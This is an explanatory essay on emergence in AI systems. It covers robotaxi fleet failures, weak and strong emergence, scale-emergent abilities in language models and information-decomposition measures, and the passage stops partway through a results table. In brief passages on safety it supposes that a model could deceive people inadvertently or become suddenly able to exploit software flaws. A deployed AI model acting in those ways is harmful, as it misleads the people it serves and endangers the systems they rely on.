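# Emergent behaviour in AI systems: what counts as emergence, and how to assess it by degree of impact

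## What emergence means and why it matters for testing AI

A system shows emergence when it has behaviour or properties that its parts do not have on their own. The term has a long history in philosophy and in the study of complex systems such as ant colonies, markets and brains. Researchers and engineers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where it matters for testing because engineers mostly test parts, such as a model, a tool or a single vehicle. Every part can pass its tests and the whole system can still do something that no test covered.

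This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this had worked in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the surge of requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. After a public hearing the following March, the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, put the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63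 instances. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The backlog explanation comes from Waymo, and outsiders can check only some of it because the company declined at the hearing to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that poor handling of the queue might have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve when the developer treats each vehicle as independent. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed these problems.

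### Parts and wholes

In *Emergence*, a review of the concept in fields from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the system has it but the individual parts do not. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single water molecule. McKenzie finds that nobody has established unpredictability or sudden change as necessary or sufficient for emergence, though people often associate it with both.

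What counts as a part depends on the question. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, gives the example of a living cell, which is a whole made of molecules and also part of an organism. Similarly, a neural network is a whole made of numerical parameters, but it can also be part of an agent that has tools and instructions, and that agent may be one of many working together. So a claim that a behaviour is emergent is incomplete unless it specifies the level, whether the network, the agent or the group of agents.

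A tester can't simply add up the results for a system's parts. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) explained why in *Mechanism & Its Alternatives*, using the example of two taps that fill a tank. Even if you have measured how much water each tap delivers per minute on its own, you can't assume that both together will deliver the sum, because if they draw on the same pipe, less may flow from each when both are open. The remote staff in the San Francisco blackout were a shared resource like that pipe. Broad argued that explaining a whole always requires two independent kinds of information: how the parts behave separately, and the law by which their behaviour combines. Component tests supply only the first.

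### Weak and strong emergence

Someone who knew the width of the pipe and the water pressure could calculate the combined flow of the taps. Philosophers disagree about whether every whole can be worked out from its parts in this way.

Broad thought that a clock's behaviour plainly follows from the arrangement of its springs and wheels together with general laws of mechanics. Broad contrasted this with a "Theory of Emergence", on which nobody could deduce the behaviour of certain wholes, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other combinations. Broad's suggested example was common salt, whose behaviour no one in 1925 could derive from the properties of sodium and chlorine, though Broad conceded that whether the theory applied to anything was controversial. Philosophers now call this strong emergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent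 Properties* (2002) treats the unpredictability as a consequence of the view, not its definition. In Broad's view, the higher level has its own basic laws, which even an ideal theorist could not learn until a first instance occurred.

Weak emergence is a smaller claim. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules that govern the parts and from the outside conditions, but only by simulating every step of the process in order. No formula or other shortcut gives the answer sooner.

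Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead. At every tick, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns are easy to predict. In a square of four live cells, each cell has three live neighbours, so the square never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of only five cells, is harder to predict. It spreads irregularly and throws off smaller moving patterns, with no sign of whether it will ever stop growing. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits within a region of 51 by 109 cells. The rule and the starting pattern completely determine this outcome, but people discovered it by running the pattern because inspection did not reveal it.

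*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports some philosophers' objection that a definition of emergence based on what people cannot derive describes the state of their knowledge, not the world. Bedau replies that the definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. The dispute makes little difference to testing, because the tester has to run the system whether no shortcut exists or nobody has found one.

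Bedau also allows for degrees of emergence. In a slightly weaker kind, a shortcut exists in principle but people must simulate in practice. Engineers probably meet this kind most often. In the blackout, an analyst who knew the rate of requests and the number of remote staff could have estimated the overload with simple arithmetic, but predicting which streets would jam, and which cars would trap which others, would have taken something close to a simulation of the fleet.

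Engineering deals only with weak emergence. A neural network is a computation, and anyone with the same parameters, inputs and random choices can in principle repeat it step by step. Max Planck Law's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), by Daria Kim, compares a single artificial neuron to a brick, which offers no shelter although a building made of bricks does. Kim argues that the network's power to predict depends entirely on its numbers and the rules for combining them. Bedau considered strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and said that no thriving research programme uses it.

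Because the behaviour of a fleet is weakly emergent, a simulation of it is informative to the extent that it reproduces the cars, staff and streets, their interactions and the conditions. If the behaviour were strongly emergent, a simulation built from accurate models of those parts could still fail to reproduce it. No simulation will ever be complete, because nobody has a full set of rules for how pedestrians and dispatchers behave, but better data can reduce this gap in knowledge.

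### Trained networks and designed software

Engineers have long tried to keep emergence out of their designs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a car. People designed it, many people know how its parts fit together, and a mechanic can replace a failed part with an identical one. Much of computer science has aimed for the same modularity, so that changing one component has a predictable effect on the whole, and has usually treated emergent behaviour as a bug.

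A neural network starts as a mathematical function full of random numbers. During training, a procedure called backpropagation gradually adjusts those numbers so that the network becomes more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. Programmers write the learning procedure, but a language model learns that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object without anyone programming these in. The trained model consists of billions of numbers, and developers find out what it can do by trying it.

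Testers of conventional software can compare what a program does with what its designers wrote down, and can trace a fault to particular lines of code. A neural network learns its behaviour in training, so its developers have no such lines to consult. Even a single model with no tools attached therefore needs to be tested as a whole.

CSET concludes that every ability a neural network attains is emergent. This is true in the broad sense of the word, but that sense does not distinguish a correct translation from a dangerous piece of advice. The label needs further distinctions to be useful to testers.

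### Capability, propensity and the configured system

A capability is what a system can do when it tries or is prompted well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and it distinguishes having a capability from displaying it on a given occasion. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks the capability. For example, a model that gets a sum wrong may get it right when prompted to work step by step.

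A propensity is how often a system does something under stated conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by gender or age. It could produce the best allocation but regularly produces a worse, unfair one, which a test of skill alone would miss.

Abilities and tendencies also need different mathematics. The standard model of test performance gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the probability changes near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. But a tendency can be too weak or too strong, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves,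 σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the result to peak at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their test items offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, so both do worse on average than if they had taken the second, even if they can calculate these values correctly.

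The method was tested on six families of language models, each pushed towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. The questions were multiple-choice and deliberately easy, so that lack of skill would not hide a tendency. It is less certain how well the result carries over to agents working on long tasks.

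*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits. An experimenter shifts a model along each trait's scale, from −3 to +3, by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives it. If changing the instructions can move a propensity that far, the measured value describes the model and its instructions together.

It helps to distinguish a model from a configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards, users and any other agents it works with. Waymo's driving software corresponds to the model. In December 2025, the configured system also included the confirmation rule, the remote staff, the queue between them, and at least several hundred other cars. The blackout failure was a failure of that whole system, so no test of the software alone could have measured it. Regulators have also begun to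 look beyond the model. According to CSET's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its affordances, meaning what its tools and access allow it to do.

### Behaviour and impact

Waymo had produced emergent behaviour in San Francisco before. In August 2024, residents beside a Waymo parking lot had been hearing the cars honk at one another at all hours for two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). Waymo explained in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* that a new feature sounded the horn when another car reversed too close. The feature had prevented low-speed collisions on the road, but the company had not expected it to go off so often in its own lots, where the cars manoeuvred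 around each other. Waymo updated the software.

In both episodes, a rule that made sense for each car produced something unwanted when many cars followed it at once. Asking only whether the behaviour was emergent does not distinguish them, although one kept some people awake until a software update and the other delayed an ambulance. Impact, meaning the consequences of a behaviour for people and institutions, depends on severity, reach, duration and reversibility, and a tester has to assess it separately from the behaviour. Good benchmark results are not enough to determine impact either. CSET warns that predicting real-world effects from benchmark scores may be harder than predicting the scores themselves.

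Much of the disagreement about emergence in AI comes from treating four questions as one: what counts as emergent, whether anyone expected it, whether it is desirable, and how much it matters. The answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. Nobody at Waymo foresaw how often the horns would sound, but little harm followed. The blackout was far more damaging, and Smith considered its conditions unusual but foreseeable.

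There are three main views of what counts as emergence. Many researchers who study language models call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and it could not be extrapolated from the smaller models' results. Some complexity scientists look for organisation among a system's parts. This can be synergy, which is information about an outcome that is available only from several parts together, or coarse-graining, in which a few summary variables replace all the details. Systems engineers tend to use the word for any behaviour of a whole system, wanted or unwanted, that its parts do not show alone.

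## Emergence as an ability that appears with scale

Most researchers who study language models use the word "emergent" for an ability that appears as models get larger. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p over those tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training text and computation (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and developers use them to estimate how good a model will be before paying for the training run.

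Scores on a particular task can be much less regular. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. One example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models from 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%.

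### The definition and its first cases

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. CSET points out that the definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both. Read literally, it would cover an ability that improved a little with every increase in size, which Wei and colleagues did not intend. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, quotes their clarification from the paper's public review that many abilities improve smoothly with scale and are not emergent, some get worse, and some never rise above chance in any model.

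Wei and colleagues mostly applied the definition using few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model answers without any change to its parameters. They plotted the scores of models of different sizes against the computation used in training. An ability is emergent on this test if scores stay close to random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it.

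"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" takes its cases from models built between 2020 and 2022, which are now outdated. One case is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. In three model families, versions with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while versions with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. Another is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word is being used. GPT-3 scored at chance on it even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM, which had no such redesign, rose above chance when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters, so both GPT-3's scores and its developers' diagnosis had been misleading.

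The definition also covers techniques that start to help only at a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with around 100 billion.

Wei and colleagues did not treat these sizes as fixed. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where two much larger models, GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, had not, possibly because PaLM's training data were better. The definition therefore works best within a series of models that differ mainly in scale.

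### Why it matters for safety

Developers can use small, cheap models to predict a large model's loss before they train it, but a scale-emergent ability does not appear in the small models. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes tasks that models consistently fail until developers scale up the same training method by a factor of five or ten, after which the larger model does well. If the ability is harmful, the first model to have it could be the one the developer is preparing to release. CSET gave the example, hypothetical at the time, of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws, which would leave defenders less time than gradual improvement would. Wei and colleagues also list inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as possible emergent risks.

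This worry applies even if nothing mysterious happens inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail scoring creates many of the jumps, but a developer who relied on those scores would still have had no warning of them.

Nobody knows the full list of abilities to test for because, as Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, the people who train a model do not explicitly specify its emergent abilities. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, people discovered GPT-3's capacity for chain-of-thought reasoning several months after its broad public deployment. The model had not changed in those months, so it already had the ability when it was deployed. Testers need to test the large model itself, since new abilities can appear with scale, and to try more than one way of prompting it, since existing abilities can go unnoticed.

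### From model size to training loss

Parameter count soon became a poor guide to ability. LLaMA-13B, which Meta released in 2023, outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although its training took less computation. Its training data was larger and better filtered.

A formula that van Duijn and colleagues reproduce shows how much the amount of text matters. Researchers fitted it to more than 400 models:

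L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of about 2.00. LLaMA-3 8B, a later model, had 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.95. If both had learned from the same kind of text, LLaMA-3 8B would have predicted it slightly better with about 1/22 as many parameters.

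In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore define emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

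On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were the exams MMLU and C-Eval and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, taking the geometric mean. Du and colleagues suggest that these four sets have a threshold because they are harder. They write the score above chance as

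f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. If the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on size as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting this equal to η and solving for N gives a threshold size of N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). The pattern that Wei and colleagues saw is then a special case, in which size stands in for loss.

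Defining emergence by loss helps explain why a small, well-trained model can beat a large one, since the small model may have the lower loss. The definition also applies within a single training run, so a developer can look for the point at which an ability appears without waiting for the next model. Du and colleagues still found a threshold when they used measures that give credit for partial confidence, but scores rose gradually, not suddenly, once loss fell below 2.2.

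The threshold does not carry over easily from one developer's models to another's. Du and colleagues held the training text, tokenization and architecture fixed, and they acknowledge that losses on different texts are not directly comparable. They suggest comparing models on a shared set of test text. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues that shows this can fail too. They continued training Llama 2 7B on Basque text alone and, separately, on Basque plus 20% English. Both versions ended up predicting unseen Basque text almost equally well, but the version trained with some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar gain.

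### Whether in-context learning explains the cases

Within 2,000 steps, the Basque-only model had lost most of its ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt, a skill that researchers call in-context learning, but its loss did not reveal this. Lu and colleagues argue that this skill accounts for most of the abilities that others have called emergent. They tested four model families on 22 tasks. Berti and colleagues report that the models did only slightly better than guessing when the prompt contained no solved examples, except on a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues conclude that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. They think that instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and good responses, mostly teaches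 a model to use the same skill without being shown examples.

If many separate abilities depend on one general skill, in-context learning, their appearance is less surprising. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) summarises a version of this argument in which in-context learning improves predictably with model size. If so, a developer could monitor that skill instead of waiting for each ability to appear.

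Berti and colleagues reply that models have improved, citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 96.4% on grade-school mathematics and o3's 87.7% on PhD-level science questions. Newer models have since overtaken both. The scores show that Lu and colleagues tested weak models, but not where the ability comes from. Both models had further training after they learned to predict text, and Lu and colleagues would attribute much of the benefit of that training to in-context learning.

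Havlík's more philosophical reply is that the ability belongs to the model as a whole. Inside the network, the examples, instructions and question are all patterns of numbers, and nothing at that level marks some of them as outside help. Havlík's conclusion seems right, since smaller models received the same examples and still failed. But it doesn't settle whether one skill improves with scale or many do, which was Lu and colleagues' question.

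For safety testing, the dispute affects what to monitor more than what to count as a capability. A model that can do something dangerous only after seeing three solved examples still has the capability, because a user who wants a harmful result can supply the examples.

### Whether a curve is enough

Havlík's main objection is that defining emergence by the shape of a graph is "too phenomenological" because it leaves out what happens inside the network. If developers had only ever trained very large models, those models would have the same abilities, produced in the same way, but nobody could call the abilities emergent without smaller models for comparison. Havlík also doubts the analogy with phase transitions such as freezing, because water freezes when its temperature falls past a critical point, not when the number of molecules changes.

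An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because there are few model sizes to compare. GPT-3's score for addition rose from 8% to 80% between two versions that differed thirteenfold in size, and models of intermediate size might have shown a more gradual rise. Chance also affects how sudden the change looks. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on simple tasks such as counting, each with a different random seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the networks split into a group that learned the task and a group that did not, and the probability of success rose smoothly with size. With only one network at each size, the results could have shown a sharp jump or a steady rise, depending on chance.

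Defenders of the definition can accept most of this. Wei and colleagues wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability, and that scale is not the only way to look at emergence. The definition describes the relation between a small model and the next one, which is what a developer asks about when deciding whether tests on the small model are a reliable guide to its successor. Havlík's alternative, like the broad sense of the word, counts all of a trained network's abilities as emergent, so it does not help a tester decide which abilities will not show up in small models.

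A more serious weakness is the lack of a mechanism to explain why an ability appears at one scale and not another. Wei and colleagues admitted that they had few compelling explanations. They suggested that a task with many sequential steps may need a network with at least a comparable number of layers, and that answering factual questions may need enough parameters to store the facts.

Gu and colleagues have since developed the idea about storage, in work that Berti and colleagues also summarise. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share, the model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity for whatever reduces loss most, which leaves out facts below some frequency. They find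 that this threshold frequency is proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size and α describes how quickly loss on web text falls with size. If α is about 0.34, as in the formula above, doubling the model's size cuts the threshold by a factor of about 2.5, so the larger model can learn some facts that were too rare for the smaller one. This explains how the recall of rare facts can emerge with scale, and the same team saw similar thresholds on simple reasoning tasks.

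### Later use, and what the definition leaves out

The 2022 definition is still the standard one. McKenzie counts more than 5,500 citations of the paper, and Berti and colleagues call its definition the most used in the academic literature. They organise their review of language models around it, though they would prefer evidence of an internal mechanism. They note that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have never been checked for one. Van Duijn and colleagues teach the same definition and the dispute over scoring in their 2026 textbook.

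The definition has little to do with harm. It covers abilities but not propensities, and it applies equally to useful and dangerous abilities. Some harms grow steadily with model size, so they don't meet the definition. For example, larger models are more likely to memorise passages of their training data. Wei and colleagues accept that such risks matter whether or not they count as emergent.

Some behaviours that appear with scale make models worse at a task. In the hindsight neglect test, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, the prompt gives examples of bets in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The model must then judge a bet whose result did not match its odds, such as a good bet that lost. Small models score at about chance, but models trained with more than roughly 10^22 operations score below chance, apparently because they have learned from the examples to judge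 a bet by its result. This behaviour is new in larger models and unwanted, but it is not an emergent ability under the 2022 definition.

The definition also covers only the model and its prompt. When Wei and colleagues suggested that broad exam knowledge might require a certain scale, they limited the claim to models without retrieval or external memory. The threshold may no longer apply if a smaller model has a search tool. Berti and colleagues discuss agents in a separate section, which includes conventions that groups of agents settle on without instruction. The number of agents in such a group, or the links between them, may vary while every model stays the same size.

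## Emergence as organisation among the parts

For complexity scientists, emergence concerns how the parts of a single system work together, so they don't need to compare that system with a smaller one. Like Havlík, they look beyond how scores change with model size.

Krakauer and colleagues look for a simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, look for information that the parts carry only in combination. Many systems meet both requirements, but some meet only one.

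### Simpler descriptions that still predict

Nobody could track every molecule in a river, but coarse-graining lets engineers predict its flow from a few quantities such as pressure and total mass. Temperature is an even simpler case, because one number replaces a list of every particle's speed. It comes from averaging the particles' kinetic energy, as *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) explains.

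Krakauer and colleagues require, as minimum evidence for emergence, a coarse-graining, which is a shorter description of a system that still predicts what it will do. The variables in this description must "screen off" the details, so that learning the details as well adds nothing important. In the San Francisco blackout, the request rate and staff numbers would be nearly enough to predict the length of the queue without information about individual cars, but not enough to predict the traffic jams.

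This standard does not require a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term usually applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and its new state has a new description.
- Compression: the system itself uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
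- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks that encodes the regularities in its data.
- Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help to solve different ones.

Emergence is harder to judge in trained systems than in physical ones. A quartz crystal produces an electric charge under pressure, although nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple parts that follow simple rules. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each of its parameters to fit a vast body of human writing. Its good performance is therefore weak evidence of emergence, since training may have put the behaviour in piece by piece. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a computer program that does nothing useful until the programmer adds the last control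 loop, which makes its performance jump without making it emergent.

Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had shown it. This could be a coarse-graining, in which the current position replaces the history of moves. But a later study claimed that the representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. They are more persuaded by Guth and Ménard's work on a convolutional network, a type often used for images. In that network, the statistical pattern of the learned weights changed form at a particular point, along with an improvement in performance.

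This standard is hard for testers to meet because they usually know what a model did but little about its internal variables. When researchers do find such a variable, testers can monitor it as well as the model's final answers.

### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues say a network has an emergent capability when it succeeds at a task using new coarse-grained representations. They define emergent intelligence as using such representations to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy and with little modification. Their example is the inverse square law, under which an effect weakens with the square of the distance from its source. Physicists apply the same law to gravity, electric charge and sound.

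A pocket calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic and easily outperforms people, but it cannot adapt one method into another. A good mathematician may calculate badly and still explain a great deal with a few ideas. Krakauer and colleagues think language models so far resemble a large collection of calculators more closely, and show emergent capability at most. Developers have trained models with enormous numbers of parameters to do well on benchmarks, with little pressure to solve problems by simple means. When researchers at Anthropic traced how a model produced its responses, they found very complex mechanisms even in simple cases.

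People can also reorganise their thinking after a sentence of explanation. In one experiment that Krakauer and colleagues cite, monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols. Both could work out the underlying context by laborious trial and error, but verbal instruction produced the same organisation of neural activity in people within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. Models change their behaviour when a prompt instructs them to, but Krakauer and colleagues would also want evidence that a compact new representation produces the change.

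Their argument is about how efficiently a system solves problems, so higher scores cannot refute it. They expect models to exceed people at many tasks, as calculators did. Efficiency matters less for safety, because a system can still find a serious software flaw by brute force.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Riedl and Rosas propose a criterion for emergence based on a measurable quantity, whereas Krakauer and colleagues do not offer a single number. Under this criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. Riedl and Rosas use partial information decomposition, a method Williams and Beer introduced in 2010.

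The method starts from mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate a limit of this measure with two letters. The reader needs both letters if one contains an encrypted message and the other contains instructions for decrypting it, but only one if both contain the same plain message. The pair gives the reader the same total information in each case, so the total does not show whether one letter is enough or both are needed.

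Partial information decomposition divides the total into four amounts. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

Redundant information is available from either part, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. An example of synergy is the exclusive-or of two independent random bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

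| Outcome | First bit alone | Second bit alone | Both bits | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two independent fair bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | All synergistic |
| A fair bit that both parts copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | All redundant |
| The first of two independent fair bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | All unique |

For the exclusive-or, neither input bit alone gives any information about the output, so the redundant and unique amounts must be zero if no amount can be negative. The one bit of information that the pair gives is therefore all synergy.

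Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Researchers need another rule to fix one of the amounts, and they disagree about which rule to use. Suppose the outcome is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1. Each bit alone gives 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and both together give 0.81. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Another rule defines synergy as the most that someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either bit on its own. Riedl and Rosas apply this second rule to the example and get 0.31 bits.

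The choice of rule can determine whether any synergy is found at all. If the outcome is just two independent bits written side by side, Williams and Beer's original measure gives one bit of redundancy and hence one bit of synergy. Critics objected to this result, and some later measures give neither. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which to use. Several properties that researchers want from a measure are incompatible, so no measure can have them all. Riedl and Rosas accept this, and advise researchers to choose a measure that suits the problem and check the result with a second one.

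The number of terms in the calculation also grows quickly with the number of parts. Two parts give 4 terms, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable at six parts.

### A practical score

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, derived a shortcut for larger systems. It compares how well a feature of the whole predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it separately:

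Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the feature (such as the centre of a flock), Xₖ is the state of part k, t is the time, and the sum runs over all the parts. A positive score is sufficient evidence of emergence, and *Greater than the parts* (2021) points out that this holds for any measure of redundancy.

One of Rosas and colleagues' examples uses the parity of a group of bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Suppose ten bits take new random values at every step, except that their parity stays the same 90% of the time. No single bit helps predict the next parity, but the current parity does, and the score is about 0.53 bits. If the parity always stayed the same, the score would be 1 bit.

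Now suppose that the ten bits are copies of one fair bit that never changes. The whole gives 1 bit of information about its own future, and each of the ten parts gives that same bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. The system has no synergy, so a negative score is reasonable. But redundancy can also make the score negative when there is synergy. Add two more bits whose individual values are random but whose exclusive-or persists, and let V include both that exclusive-or and the copied value. The whole now gives 2 bits about its future, and the score is 2 − 10 = −8 even though the system contains 1 bit of synergy, so a negative score doesn't show whether a system has synergy.

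The two versions of the complexity scientists' view also give different results for the ten copies. One variable can replace all ten and predict the future perfectly, which meets Krakauer and colleagues' minimum requirement for emergence, though they do not consider it sufficient. Riedl and Rosas would find nothing emergent, because any one copy already contains all the information in the ten.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects the score by adding back information that was subtracted more than once. For the ten copies, the correction adds 9 bits and gives 0, which is the right amount of synergy. In simulations of ten birds, a flock that circled in a rigid formation scored −1.39 before the correction and 0.66 after the first step of the correction. The score for ten real fish swimming in a tank rose from about zero to 0.98.

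The correction can change how systems rank against each other, as well as whether a score is positive or negative. Without it, a looser flock scored higher than the rigid one, but the full correction reversed their order. The full correction also requires choosing a redundancy measure, which the simpler score did not.

### The group guessing experiment

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeded if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and did not know the group's size. If all ten react to the feedback in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to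 respond differently. Groups of people can solve the task reliably by settling into specialised roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a description of a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who lives in Berlin and likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt, named after the ability to reason about what others think, kept the persona and added instructions to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement the group.

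Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts, but the patterns of coordination did. For the practical score, Riedl used the group's error as the feature of the whole. A separate test measured synergy between pairs of agents, using both agents' next guesses as the outcome. Riedl also measured how well three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error, and tested whether agents differed consistently from one another.

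| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical score above zero | Yes (p < 10⁻¹⁵) | Yes (p < 10⁻⁶) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
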